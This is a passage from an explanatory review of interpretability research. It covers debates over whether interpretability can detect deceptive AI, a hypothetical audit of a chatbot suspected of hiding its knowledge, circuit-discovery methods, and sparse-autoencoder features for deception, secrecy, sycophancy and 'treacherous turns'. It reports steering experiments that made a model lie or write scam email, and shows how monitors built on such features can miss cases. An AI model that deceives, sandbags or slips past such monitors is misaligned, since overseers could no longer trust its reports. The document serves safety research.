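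The best available reply, in Olah's essay, is that claims about behaviour might break down into claims about circuits. Researchers could then check what the gun feature does, for instance whether it leads to a warning or to instructions for building a gun. Segerie regarded this as the same plan with circuits in place of features. This plan is better but much larger, because a million features form about 500 billion pairs. Segerie's objection defeats any attempt to sort features into safe and dangerous ones, but a list might still help people trace dangerous behaviour. He later wrote that feature lists had worked better than he expected, though he still found it unclear how to base a safety argument on one.

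His second criticism was of the hope that interpretability could detect deception. He estimated that the field had reached only level 2 of Hubinger's eight levels, while detecting deception required level 7 or 8. He also quoted a more awkward point from Hubinger, that a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a factory robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Researchers could examine every part of such a model and find no plan, yet it might still seize power if it got the chance. Precursor checking partly addresses this problem, because researchers could look for long-term aims instead of a finished plan, but they would have to be right about which aims matter.

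Segerie preferred to keep models reasoning in readable English, and thought there was about a 60% chance that the first human-level systems would need to reason this way. In the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Hubinger replied that methods which don't look inside the model are even harder, since a deceptive model doesn't have to write down its deception legibly. Segerie's preference was reasonable in 2023, when monitoring written reasoning took much less work than interpreting activations. It has become riskier as models have learned to solve more problems without writing out the steps. But Hubinger's reply only compares the two approaches, and both could fail.

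Other critics argued that a network could in principle hide a behaviour as securely as encryption hides a message. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* answers that researchers deal only with networks that training can produce, and that learned algorithms are unlikely to be so well hidden. This seems a sound reply to a claim of impossibility, but it doesn't estimate how hard hidden behaviour will be to find. In 2025 a commenter on Segerie's post said its pessimism about detecting deception was out of date. OpenAI researchers had found a feature that was more active in a model trained to cheat, even though the model passed their main test for misalignment.

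Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, made a more practical complaint in the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts he discussed on AXRP in May 2023. Engineers working on real systems hardly used interpretability tools, and Casper thought this should worry researchers who hoped to make such systems safe. As Segerie summarises the posts, Casper also criticised researchers for picking favourable examples, concentrating on toy problems and relying too heavily on human effort. He wanted them to judge interpretability by the same standard as any other way of solving an engineering problem. Commenting as scasper, he said much of the unproductive work on toy problems came from failing to recognise how closely reverse engineering resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs.

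Casper's remedy was to plant faults and test whether the tools could find them. His benchmark used Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Because the testers know what they planted, they can score a tool by how often it finds the Trojans, not by how convincing its pictures or explanations of neurons seem.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought that Segerie was asking for the wrong kind of justification. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and he considered interpretability the best route to a principled understanding of neural networks. Segerie answered that the same argument could defend almost any line of research. Segerie has a point, because Ngo's reply is a good reason to have such a field but doesn't help a researcher choose a project or decide how many people should work in the field.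 Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably doing interpretability. At one training programme in 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability.

Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Segerie's post, proposed a demanding standard for success: researchers should be able to explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model well enough to build a model that performs as well as one trained with 90% of the computing power. He estimated that the curve-detector work from InceptionV1 had recovered about half of the relevant loss. By his standard, that was probably equivalent to well under 10% of the computing power, because the last improvements in loss take the most computing power. He also thought that a full explanation would probably be at most 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a trillion parameters, that means at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

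Greenblatt's standard uses a random sample, which addresses Casper's complaint about hand-picked examples. By that standard, Olah's plan looks a long way from being achieved. The standard matters less for someone who only wants to catch one deceptive model, although Greenblatt doubted that working up from small parts would be an easier way to reach even that goal.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind defended interpretability as a way to give people who oversee AI new capabilities. For example, two AI systems debating a question might be able to point out flaws in each other's internal reasoning as well as in their stated arguments. Like Ngo, he didn't try to work backward from such uses to choose current projects. But he had become somewhat less enthusiastic about tracing circuits by hand in simple algorithmic tasks and keener on practical tasks, because people who misunderstand a model will fail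 at them. That comes close to accepting Casper's argument. Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah.

Segerie also worried that interpretability could do harm, either by helping companies build more powerful models or by giving them false confidence. Shah pointed out that any technique for building aligned models could also help someone build more capable ones, so the first objection wasn't specific to interpretability. Segerie has since mostly dropped the claim that useful findings would be too dangerous to publish. The risk of false confidence is harder to dismiss, and a test with planted faults is one of the few ways to measure it.

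### Five researchers with one year

Suppose a chatbot does surprisingly badly on questions about dangerous chemistry, and its developer wants to know whether the model is hiding what it knows. Five researchers have full access to the weights and a combined 10,000 or so working hours. None of the four authors wrote a plan for this case, but their arguments suggest how each would begin.

| Starting point | What the team would do in its first year | What it could conclude if it found nothing |
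|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Explain components that are active on the chemistry questions, and run auditing games on altered copies of the chatbot | Depends on how many altered copies it caught |
| Nanda | Write pairs of multiple-choice questions that differ only in whether they mention a test, then use patching to find heads that lower the right answer's logit | These questions did not trigger the behaviour, or the chatbot does not know the answers |
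| Wentworth | Find and change the goal of a small maze-solving network, then look for a similar search process in the chatbot | The chatbot has no such process, or the team missed it |
| Olah | Separate the overlapping features in part of the chatbot, then examine those that are active when it answers badly | Little, until the list is nearly complete |

Hubinger's team would probably also try an experiment he suggested for small models. Researchers can use a measure based on the OV matrix to identify attention heads that copy tokens. The team could train a network until the measure classified all its heads as copying heads, then check whether some had learned to do something else. If they had, the team would know not to train the chatbot against a similar measure.

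Nanda's team has the best chance of finding something definite within the year. If the right answer's logit fell whenever a question mentioned a test, and patching two attention heads restored it, that would be good evidence that the chatbot can answer correctly but suppresses the answer. The reason for this would still be unclear, because safety training may have taught it to avoid dangerous chemistry whenever a prompt sounds official.

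Wentworth's team could learn the most if it succeeded, since it might find out what the chatbot is trying to achieve. It is also the most likely to end the year with no results, because both of his assumptions have to hold. Olah's team would spend most of its time on superposition. If it found a feature that seemed to represent withholding information, it would still have to show that the feature caused the wrong answers.

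Auditing games are the only part of these plans that would let the developer estimate how much to trust a negative result. Suppose the team makes 20 copies of the chatbot and trains ten of them to hide their knowledge of some harmless subject. Auditors who don't know which copies are which catch eight of the ten and wrongly accuse one of the other ten. If the developer initially put the chance that the chatbot was hiding something at 10%, an accusation from the same auditors should raise that estimate to about 47%, while a clean report should lower it to about 2%. These figures apply only if a chatbot that learned to hide its knowledge in ordinary training would do so in much the same way as the altered copies.

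## 2023–2024: Circuit analysis meets larger models

The best-understood circuit in a real language model came from GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. In 2023 researchers tried the same methods on a model about 600 times larger. Whether circuit analysis "scales" can refer to three questions with different answers: whether computers can run the experiments, whether people can keep up with the interpretation, and whether the explanations stay both true and short.

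### How Chinchilla picks a letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. They used multiple-choice questions from six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does well. MMLU is a benchmark of about 16,000 questions on subjects from high-school biology to accounting.

As with the earlier tasks, the answer is a single token, but small models can't do this one. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time on the whole benchmark, while a 7-billion-parameter version managed 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller model reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it could apparently identify some correct answers but not match them to their letters. Lieberum and colleagues studied only this matching. They didn't study how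 Chinchilla determines which answer is right, which is probably the harder part and the more important one for safety.

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,200 components if each MLP counts as one. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers could measure how much each component adds directly to the logit of the correct letter in a single run. Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, supplied 80% of the positive contributions. The researchers then replaced these components' outputs with those from a question that had a different right answer. Chinchilla mostly switched to the other question's letter, which is good evidence that these components matter.

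The most interesting part of the circuit seems to work as follows.

1. At the last token of the prompt, "content gatherer" heads read from the text of the correct answer.
2. Their output changes the queries of "correct letter" heads, which then attend to the letter that labels that answer.
3. The correct letter heads copy the letter and raise its logit.

The letters alone are not enough, because a transformer processes text from left to right, and its representation of the token "B" can't include information about the answer that comes after it. Lieberum and colleagues tested only parts of this account, and the behavior of many other heads seemed to make much less sense. Some attended mainly to one fixed letter regardless of the answer.

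They next asked what information the correct letter heads use. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the labels shouldn't matter.

| Change to the questions | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation, or no introductory sentence | Little difference |
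| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | The compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| The digits 1 to 4 | Chinchilla itself did badly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The heads therefore use something like list position, mixed with something specific to the letters A to D. When B was the right answer, patching almost any of the 45 components individually had the opposite of the expected effect, and the researchers didn't know why.

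### Automating the search

Finding these components took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates one stage of it. A researcher still chooses the behaviour, writes pairs of prompts and decides which parts of the model to treat as units. ACDC then looks for the connections, or edges, that the behaviour depends on.

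1. Start with every edge in the model, and go through the components from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge into a component, temporarily replace what it carries with the value from the contrasting prompt.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities have moved from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

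On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It did less well on the two-name sentences, where it tended to miss the negative name movers because it keeps whatever supports the behaviour. Its results also depended heavily on the threshold and the measure.

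The order of the tests can matter too. If two heads supply the same information, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which is now essential.

ACDC's running time also grows quickly with model size. It runs the model at least once for each edge, and the number of edges grows with roughly the square of the number of components. Doubling a model's layers therefore gives it about four times as many edges and makes each run twice as long, so the search takes about eight times as long.

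### Estimating every patch at once

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a much cheaper approximation. Training software can already calculate a gradient, which indicates how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. Attribution patching assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to the patched value:

estimated effect = (patched activation − original activation) × gradient

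If an activation goes from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimate is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. For an activation with many entries, the researcher adds up the products. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients, give an estimate for every component. For GPT-2 XL, with 1,200 heads and a prompt of 100 tokens, exact patching would take 120,000 runs. Nanda estimated that the approximation would be about 30,000 times faster.

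The saving is far larger for Chinchilla. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron-token combinations for a single 1,024-token prompt. At one run per second, patching them individually would take 85 years.

The approximation fails when the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a large change. Suppose a head's score for one token is 10 higher than its score for the only alternative, which gives that token 99.995% of the attention. A patch that lowers the score by 12 cuts the token's share to 12%. But near the starting point, attention barely changes with the score, so attribution patching predicts a drop of only about 0.05 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and approximating only the later steps.

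They also found components that raise a logit directly but lower it through later layers. When the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either can make an important component look irrelevant. To catch these cases, they repeated the estimate with the gradient through a different layer blocked each time, which takes one extra backward pass per layer. Nanda had recommended using the method to generate hypotheses and exact patching to check the best candidates. That check catches false positives, but it misses important components that the estimate ranks near the bottom. Kramár and colleagues therefore patched random groups of low-ranked components to put a statistical limit on what they might have missed.

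*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the same estimate to edges and kept those with the highest scores. In a small model, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in exact patching results. Even so, across three tasks, the method was better overall than ACDC at recovering the circuits that people had found by hand.

Agreement with a circuit that researchers found by hand is a weak test of whether a new circuit is faithful, because one missing edge can disconnect a circuit that otherwise looks right. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that, for the two-name sentences, the smallest circuit from edge attribution patching that included at least 90% of the hand-found circuit's components had a faithfulness of 0%.

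Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) compared both methods with their own in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Edge Pruning gives every edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its original value is mixed with the contrasting one. It adjusts all the numbers together, rewarding agreement with the full model and penalising the number of edges that remain. The table shows results for GPT-2 small on varied two-name sentences, with one processor and about 3.4% of the edges kept.

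| Method | Time, 200 examples | Time, 400 examples | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 11.3 hours | Not run | 0.92 |
| Edge attribution patching | 21 seconds | 43 seconds | 3.4 hours | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 49 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.25 |

Attribution patching was almost 900 times faster than ACDC on 200 examples, but its circuit was far less faithful. Only Edge Pruning did better here than choosing between the two names at random, which would score 0.69.

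Later comparisons haven't settled which approach is best. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that attribution methods and learned masks like those of Edge Pruning located circuits best. But according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits found by a refined form of edge attribution patching recovered only 2–15% of the original accuracy in models above 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. A fast method that works on one task and model may therefore need to be checked again on another.

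### Networks that repair themselves

All of these methods infer a component's importance from the effect of changing it. Wang and colleagues had already seen that removing the name movers in GPT-2 small caused backup heads to take over. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" (McGrath et al., 2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. The experiments replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported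 that answer was removed. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Compensation by later layers can reverse a ranking of layers by importance. Suppose one layer adds 10 to a logit, and later layers make up 7 of that when it is removed. Ablation gives it an importance of 3. Another layer that adds only 4, with no compensation, scores 4 and looks more important.

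One explanation for the backup heads had been dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages redundancy. DeepMind had trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so it can't be the whole cause. Since the repair is usually incomplete, ablation still gives some evidence of what a component does. The problem is more serious for attempts to make a model safe by deleting a harmful component, because other parts might take over its function. But McGrath and colleagues studied only factual recall, so their results don't show how often that would happen.

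### Patching the wrong place

Researchers often want to patch a single direction within a component's activations because they expect a feature to lie along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as expected even though the model normally computes the answer elsewhere.

A made-up example with two numbers shows how. The first number is 1 for prompts about France and −1 for prompts about Italy, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on all ordinary prompts, though later layers would favour "Rome" if it became negative. Prompts about France therefore give (1, 0) and prompts about Italy give (−1, 0), and the model uses something other than these two numbers to choose between "Paris" and "Rome".

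A researcher now patches only the diagonal direction, along which both numbers rise or fall together. Moving France to Italy's position on the diagonal subtracts 1 from each number and gives (0, −1). The second number is now negative, so the model favours "Rome". The researcher concludes that the diagonal stores the country, but the patch has switched on a dormant pathway. Patching both numbers completely would give (−1, 0) and leave the output unchanged, which is a useful warning sign.

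*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that this definition counts even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. It also attributes the illusions they found in practice to how they trained and evaluated their patches.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues never claimed that patching a direction is always misleading, and they looked for additional evidence that could support it. The objection weakens their definition, but a successful patch alone still isn't enough to locate a computation. It is unclear how often researchers are fooled. The question matters most to someone who wants to monitor or edit the mechanism, since a monitor on a dormant pathway would detect nothing during normal use.

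### More than one right answer

Finding the right circuit is difficult even with perfect experiments. GPT-2 small has 32,000 edges, which allow 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many precise versions of the problem are intractable even for multilayer perceptrons, and that finding an approximate answer is often intractable too. These results concern the worst case, so trained networks may be easier. ACDC and similar methods do find useful circuits, but none can guarantee finding the smallest or best one.

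A network's behaviour may also have no single best explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm passed the causal tests, and one algorithm could match several different parts of the network.

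Some of this is harmless. Two circuits might differ only in which of two duplicate heads they include, and either would be good enough to predict the model's behaviour on familiar inputs. It is more worrying in an audit, because if a harmless explanation and a harmful one both fit every test so far, finding the harmless one first is little evidence that it is true. It is uncertain how common this is in large models, where nobody can list all the candidate explanations.

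### Compute, labour and short explanations

Computing power was the easiest of the three scaling problems to reduce. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 processors to apply Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges. At the speed of their GPT-2 small test, ACDC would need 26 days for that many edges. Each run of the larger model takes roughly 100 times as much computation, so the total would be about seven years on one processor. Most comparisons still involve small models, though. The largest model in the circuit-finding part of the *MIB* benchmark has eight billion parameters, according to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which describes a newer method that leads that part's ranking.

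The human labour of interpreting a circuit is harder to reduce. Bhaskar and colleagues studied how CodeLlama evaluates expressions such as "(not False) and True". They found a circuit with 1,041 edges for prompts that gave only instructions, and one with 1,464 edges for prompts with worked examples. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism in both cases. But the researchers examined only a small region by hand. If each edge took half an hour, one person would need 13 weeks of full-time work to examine the smaller circuit, which covers only one simple skill.

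The smaller circuit was also less faithful than its average score suggests. Its accuracy was 79%, close to the full model's 82%, but it gave the same answer as the full model only 90% of the time.

Lieberum and colleagues tried to describe the correct letter heads as a short program that finds the position of the right answer in the list and copies the label at that position. The program is easy to understand but not fully accurate, because the heads don't treat all labels alike. The researchers expected this difference to matter for unusual inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D. They saw no easy way to express such exceptions in code, and thought a detailed account would probably have to keep the original matrices.

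Better units of description might resolve that conflict, but more processors won't. Lieberum and colleagues had treated each of the 13 MLPs as a single component, without separating the thousands of neurons inside, and they suspected that groups of those neurons encoded several features in superposition.

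## 2022–2024: Superposition and the attempt to list every feature

Olah and colleagues proposed superposition as a hypothesis in 2020. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained for the purpose. Within two years, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had used the idea to extract millions of features from commercial models.

### Three features in two dimensions

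The toy network receives a list of feature values, *x*, squeezes it into a shorter list, *h*, and then tries to recover the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of the weight matrix *W* is the direction that stores one feature. Multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ measures how far *h* points along each direction. The model then adds a learned adjustment, *b*, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Training reduces the squared error between *x* and *x*′, with more weight on important features.

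Two dimensions have room for only two features at right angles. Suppose the network instead stores three features, A, B and C, as arrows of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart. The overlap between any two arrows is cos 120° = −0.5. With *b* at zero, the network reads the features as follows.

| Active features | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
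| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, the network recovers it exactly, because ReLU removes the negative overlaps. When two are active, the network outputs each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature has the value 1 with probability *p*, independently of the others, and 0 otherwise. The expected squared error of the triangle is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. If the network instead stores two features perfectly and always guesses the average for the third, the error is *p*(1 − *p*). The triangle is better whenever *p* is below one-third, and when *p* is 1% its error is about 65 times smaller. Many features of language are far rarer than that. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that few tokens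 refer to Martin Luther King.

The trained networks behaved as this reasoning predicts. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. Another network learned to approximate the absolute values of more features than it had neurons, although the obvious method needs two neurons per feature.

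The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that a model with a few thousand dimensions could represent millions of features. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly peculiar to their toy networks, and said it was very unclear what would generalise to real ones.

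They thought researchers could deal with superposition by training models that don't use it, by finding the overlapping features in an ordinary model afterwards, or by doing both. Anthropic's researchers tried the first approach and gave up. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why with an example of a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to one context, the model predicts the next token perfectly there but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two unrelated contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron even where there is no superposition.

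### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

That left the search for features in ordinary models. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list. Let *x* now be the model's activations at one token. The autoencoder computes

*fᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ* · *x* + *cᵢ*)

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

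and training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + …)

Here *fᵢ* is how active feature *i* is. The encoder weights *eᵢ* and the offset *cᵢ* determine what activates it, while *dᵢ* is its direction in the model's activations. Adding up the active directions and a constant *b* gives the reconstruction, *x̂*.

The squared term in the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The other term penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Without it, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations well from thousands of features at once, and none of them would have to mean anything. The penalty multiplies *fᵢ* by the length of *dᵢ* because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every *fᵢ* tiny and lengthening the directions to compensate.

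The method relies on features being rarely active, which is also what makes superposition worthwhile. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), from a separate group, argues that if features overlap only because they are rarely active, each set of activations should be the sum of a few directions. Researchers don't have to specify the features in advance, so the autoencoder might find one they hadn't thought to look for. Mathematicians have stronger algorithms for this problem, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features the model itself cannot access.

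The penalty on activity also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are. Suppose only one feature is active, with true strength *a*, and the autoencoder records it as *f*. The loss is then (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if that value is negative. With λ at 5, a feature of strength 10 is recorded as 7.5, and one of strength 2 is recorded as zero. Researchers call this shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided it by replacing the penalty with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features at each token and sets the rest to zero.

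### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues started with a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, which they called the simplest language model they profoundly didn't understand. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The main autoencoder split the activity of these neurons into 4,096 features, including separate ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as text.

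To test whether such features came only from patterns in the text, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the result. This autoencoder found many features for single tokens, but the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. The more interesting features therefore depended on the trained model as well as the text.

Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested autoencoders on a commercial model. They trained versions with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and other languages, and also in photographs, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held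 this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English, and it responded to division by zero. Forcing it on made the model report an error in correct code. Setting it to a strongly negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the error. Such experiments are better evidence than a list of texts that activate the feature, because the autoencoder is trained without information about what later layers do with it.

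Most of the features did not simply duplicate individual neurons. In a random sample, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. Randomly chosen neurons were also harder to interpret than randomly chosen features, though some researchers argued in 2026 that neurons in very large models don't need to be broken down into features.

The largest autoencoders of this period are difficult to compare, partly because each group measured success differently.

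| | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One-layer transformer | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
| Activations | MLP neurons | Residual stream, halfway through | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through |
| Features | 4,096 in the main run | 34 million | 16 million |
| Never active in a large sample | Not given here | About 65% | 7% |
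| What the reconstruction kept | 79% of the MLP's benefit to prediction | At least 65% of the variance in the activations | Performance of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power |

The GPT-4 autoencoder looks much better by one measure than by another. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue. By the usual measure, the reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the performance lost when those activations are set to zero. But zeroing the whole residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction, which was a tenth of what GPT-4 had used.

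That is far below the 90% that Ryan Greenblatt suggested in 2023 as a standard for explanations. It is also an upper limit on what anyone understood, since it counts every feature the autoencoder used, whether or not a person could interpret it. Gao and colleagues reported that a large fraction of the features' activations, especially in GPT-4, still lacked a single clear meaning. This loss also came from replacing just one layer, while an explanation of the whole model would have to replace many.

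### Features for deception, flattery and weapons

Templeton and colleagues went looking for features that might matter for safety. They couldn't read the whole list, so they used a few shortcuts:

- They gave the model a prompt about a topic and looked at the most active features.
- They kept features that were active on every prompt in a set, such as stories of AI systems pretending to be good, and discarded those that were also active on contrasting prompts.
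- They inspected features whose directions lay close to one they had already found.
- They estimated which features most affected a particular output, such as "cannot" in reply to a request for a drug recipe.

The estimates of influence mattered because the most active features are often not those that most affect the answer. When the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the five with the largest effect on "Sacramento" but ranked only 70th by activity.

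These searches found features for insecure code, hidden entry points in software, sycophantic praise, manipulation, secrecy, biological weapons and scam emails. The researchers named two others "treacherous turns" and "biding time and hiding strength", after worries about AI systems that cooperate until they are powerful enough to rebel. The texts that activated these two features most were more ordinary, including complaints about companies that change their terms after a takeover and film dialogue about waiting for revenge.

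The features changed the model's behaviour. When the feature for sycophantic praise was set to five times its maximum activation, the model told a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" that they were an unmatched genius. With the secrecy feature at the same strength, it wrote a plan to lie to the user. The scam feature made it write a fraudulent email it would normally refuse to write.

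It is unsurprising that the model has such features, because its training text is full of betrayals, flatterers and killer robots, and it couldn't summarise *Othello* without having learned about betrayal. Templeton and colleagues stress that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and that the mere existence of these features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. The steering experiments add little evidence of danger, because they push a feature far beyond its normal range. They show that the model can produce the behaviour when forced to, which users had already shown by tricking models into it.

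The same caution applies to the model's representation of itself. Questions such as "How do you feel?" activated features for ghosts, robots, AI that escapes human control, and people who say they are fine when they aren't. A feature for dangerous AI might be active because the model is about to output a denial that it is dangerous.

In the most useful experiment, the model produced a falsehood without any steering. The researchers asked it to forget a word, which a transformer can't do while the word is still in its prompt, and it claimed to have done so. Just before the answer, a feature for internal conflict was active. When they raised that feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Raising a feature for honesty also worked. The researchers used the list of features to find something they hadn't expected, which is its main advantage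 over a probe. But they tested only one simple prompt, and nobody checked how often the conflict feature is active when the model tells the truth, which an auditor would need to know.

Templeton and colleagues said they had shown only that many of these features could plausibly be useful for safety, not that any were. In a few small tests, their features usually steered the model better than directions calculated from the same handful of examples, but larger comparisons with simple methods in 2025 were a harder test.

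### Who reads 34 million features?

The largest list of features for Claude 3 Sonnet has 33,554,432 entries. Reading them at one minute each would take about 559,000 hours, or 280 working years of 2,000 hours. Skipping the features that were never active leaves about 12 million, which would take 100 years, and these cover only one layer of one model. A minute is also rather short, since it took a series of experiments to work out what the code-error feature represents.

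Researchers therefore had language models write the labels. OpenAI had introduced the approach for neurons in 2023, and Anthropic's groups used a version of it for features:

1. Collect texts that activate a feature, along with its strength at each token.
2. Ask a language model to describe what these texts have in common.
3. Give a language model only the description and some new text, and have it predict the feature's strength at each token.
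4. Score the description by how well the predictions correlate with the real strengths.

In the one-layer model, Claude's descriptions of features scored well above its descriptions of neurons. Bricken and colleagues also had a language model use each description to predict which tokens the feature or neuron makes more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Random features of Claude 3 Sonnet were also easier for Claude 3 Opus to describe than neurons were. The labels made searching much faster because a researcher could see at a glance what a feature was probably about.

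But a high score doesn't guarantee a good label. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores highly because the method mostly measures how many of the feature's active cases a label covers. Suppose "stop" appears 1,000 times in some text, 100 of them after "don't" or "can't". The label covers all 100 but is wrong about the other 900. Gao and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as lists grow and features become more specific.

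For a safety monitor, missing a case is a more serious error than a false alarm. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of a few hand-picked features, and the strong activations nearly always matched the label. They had much more trouble measuring whether a feature is active every time its subject comes up. A feature labelled "deception" could activate only on deceptive texts and still miss nine-tenths of them. Its label would look accurate, but a monitor built on it would be nearly useless. Measuring the misses would require a representative sample of everything the label covers, which is hard to collect for something as broad as deception.

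Most features also become less specific when they activate weakly. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues weren't very worried about this, because strong activations have the most effect on behaviour.

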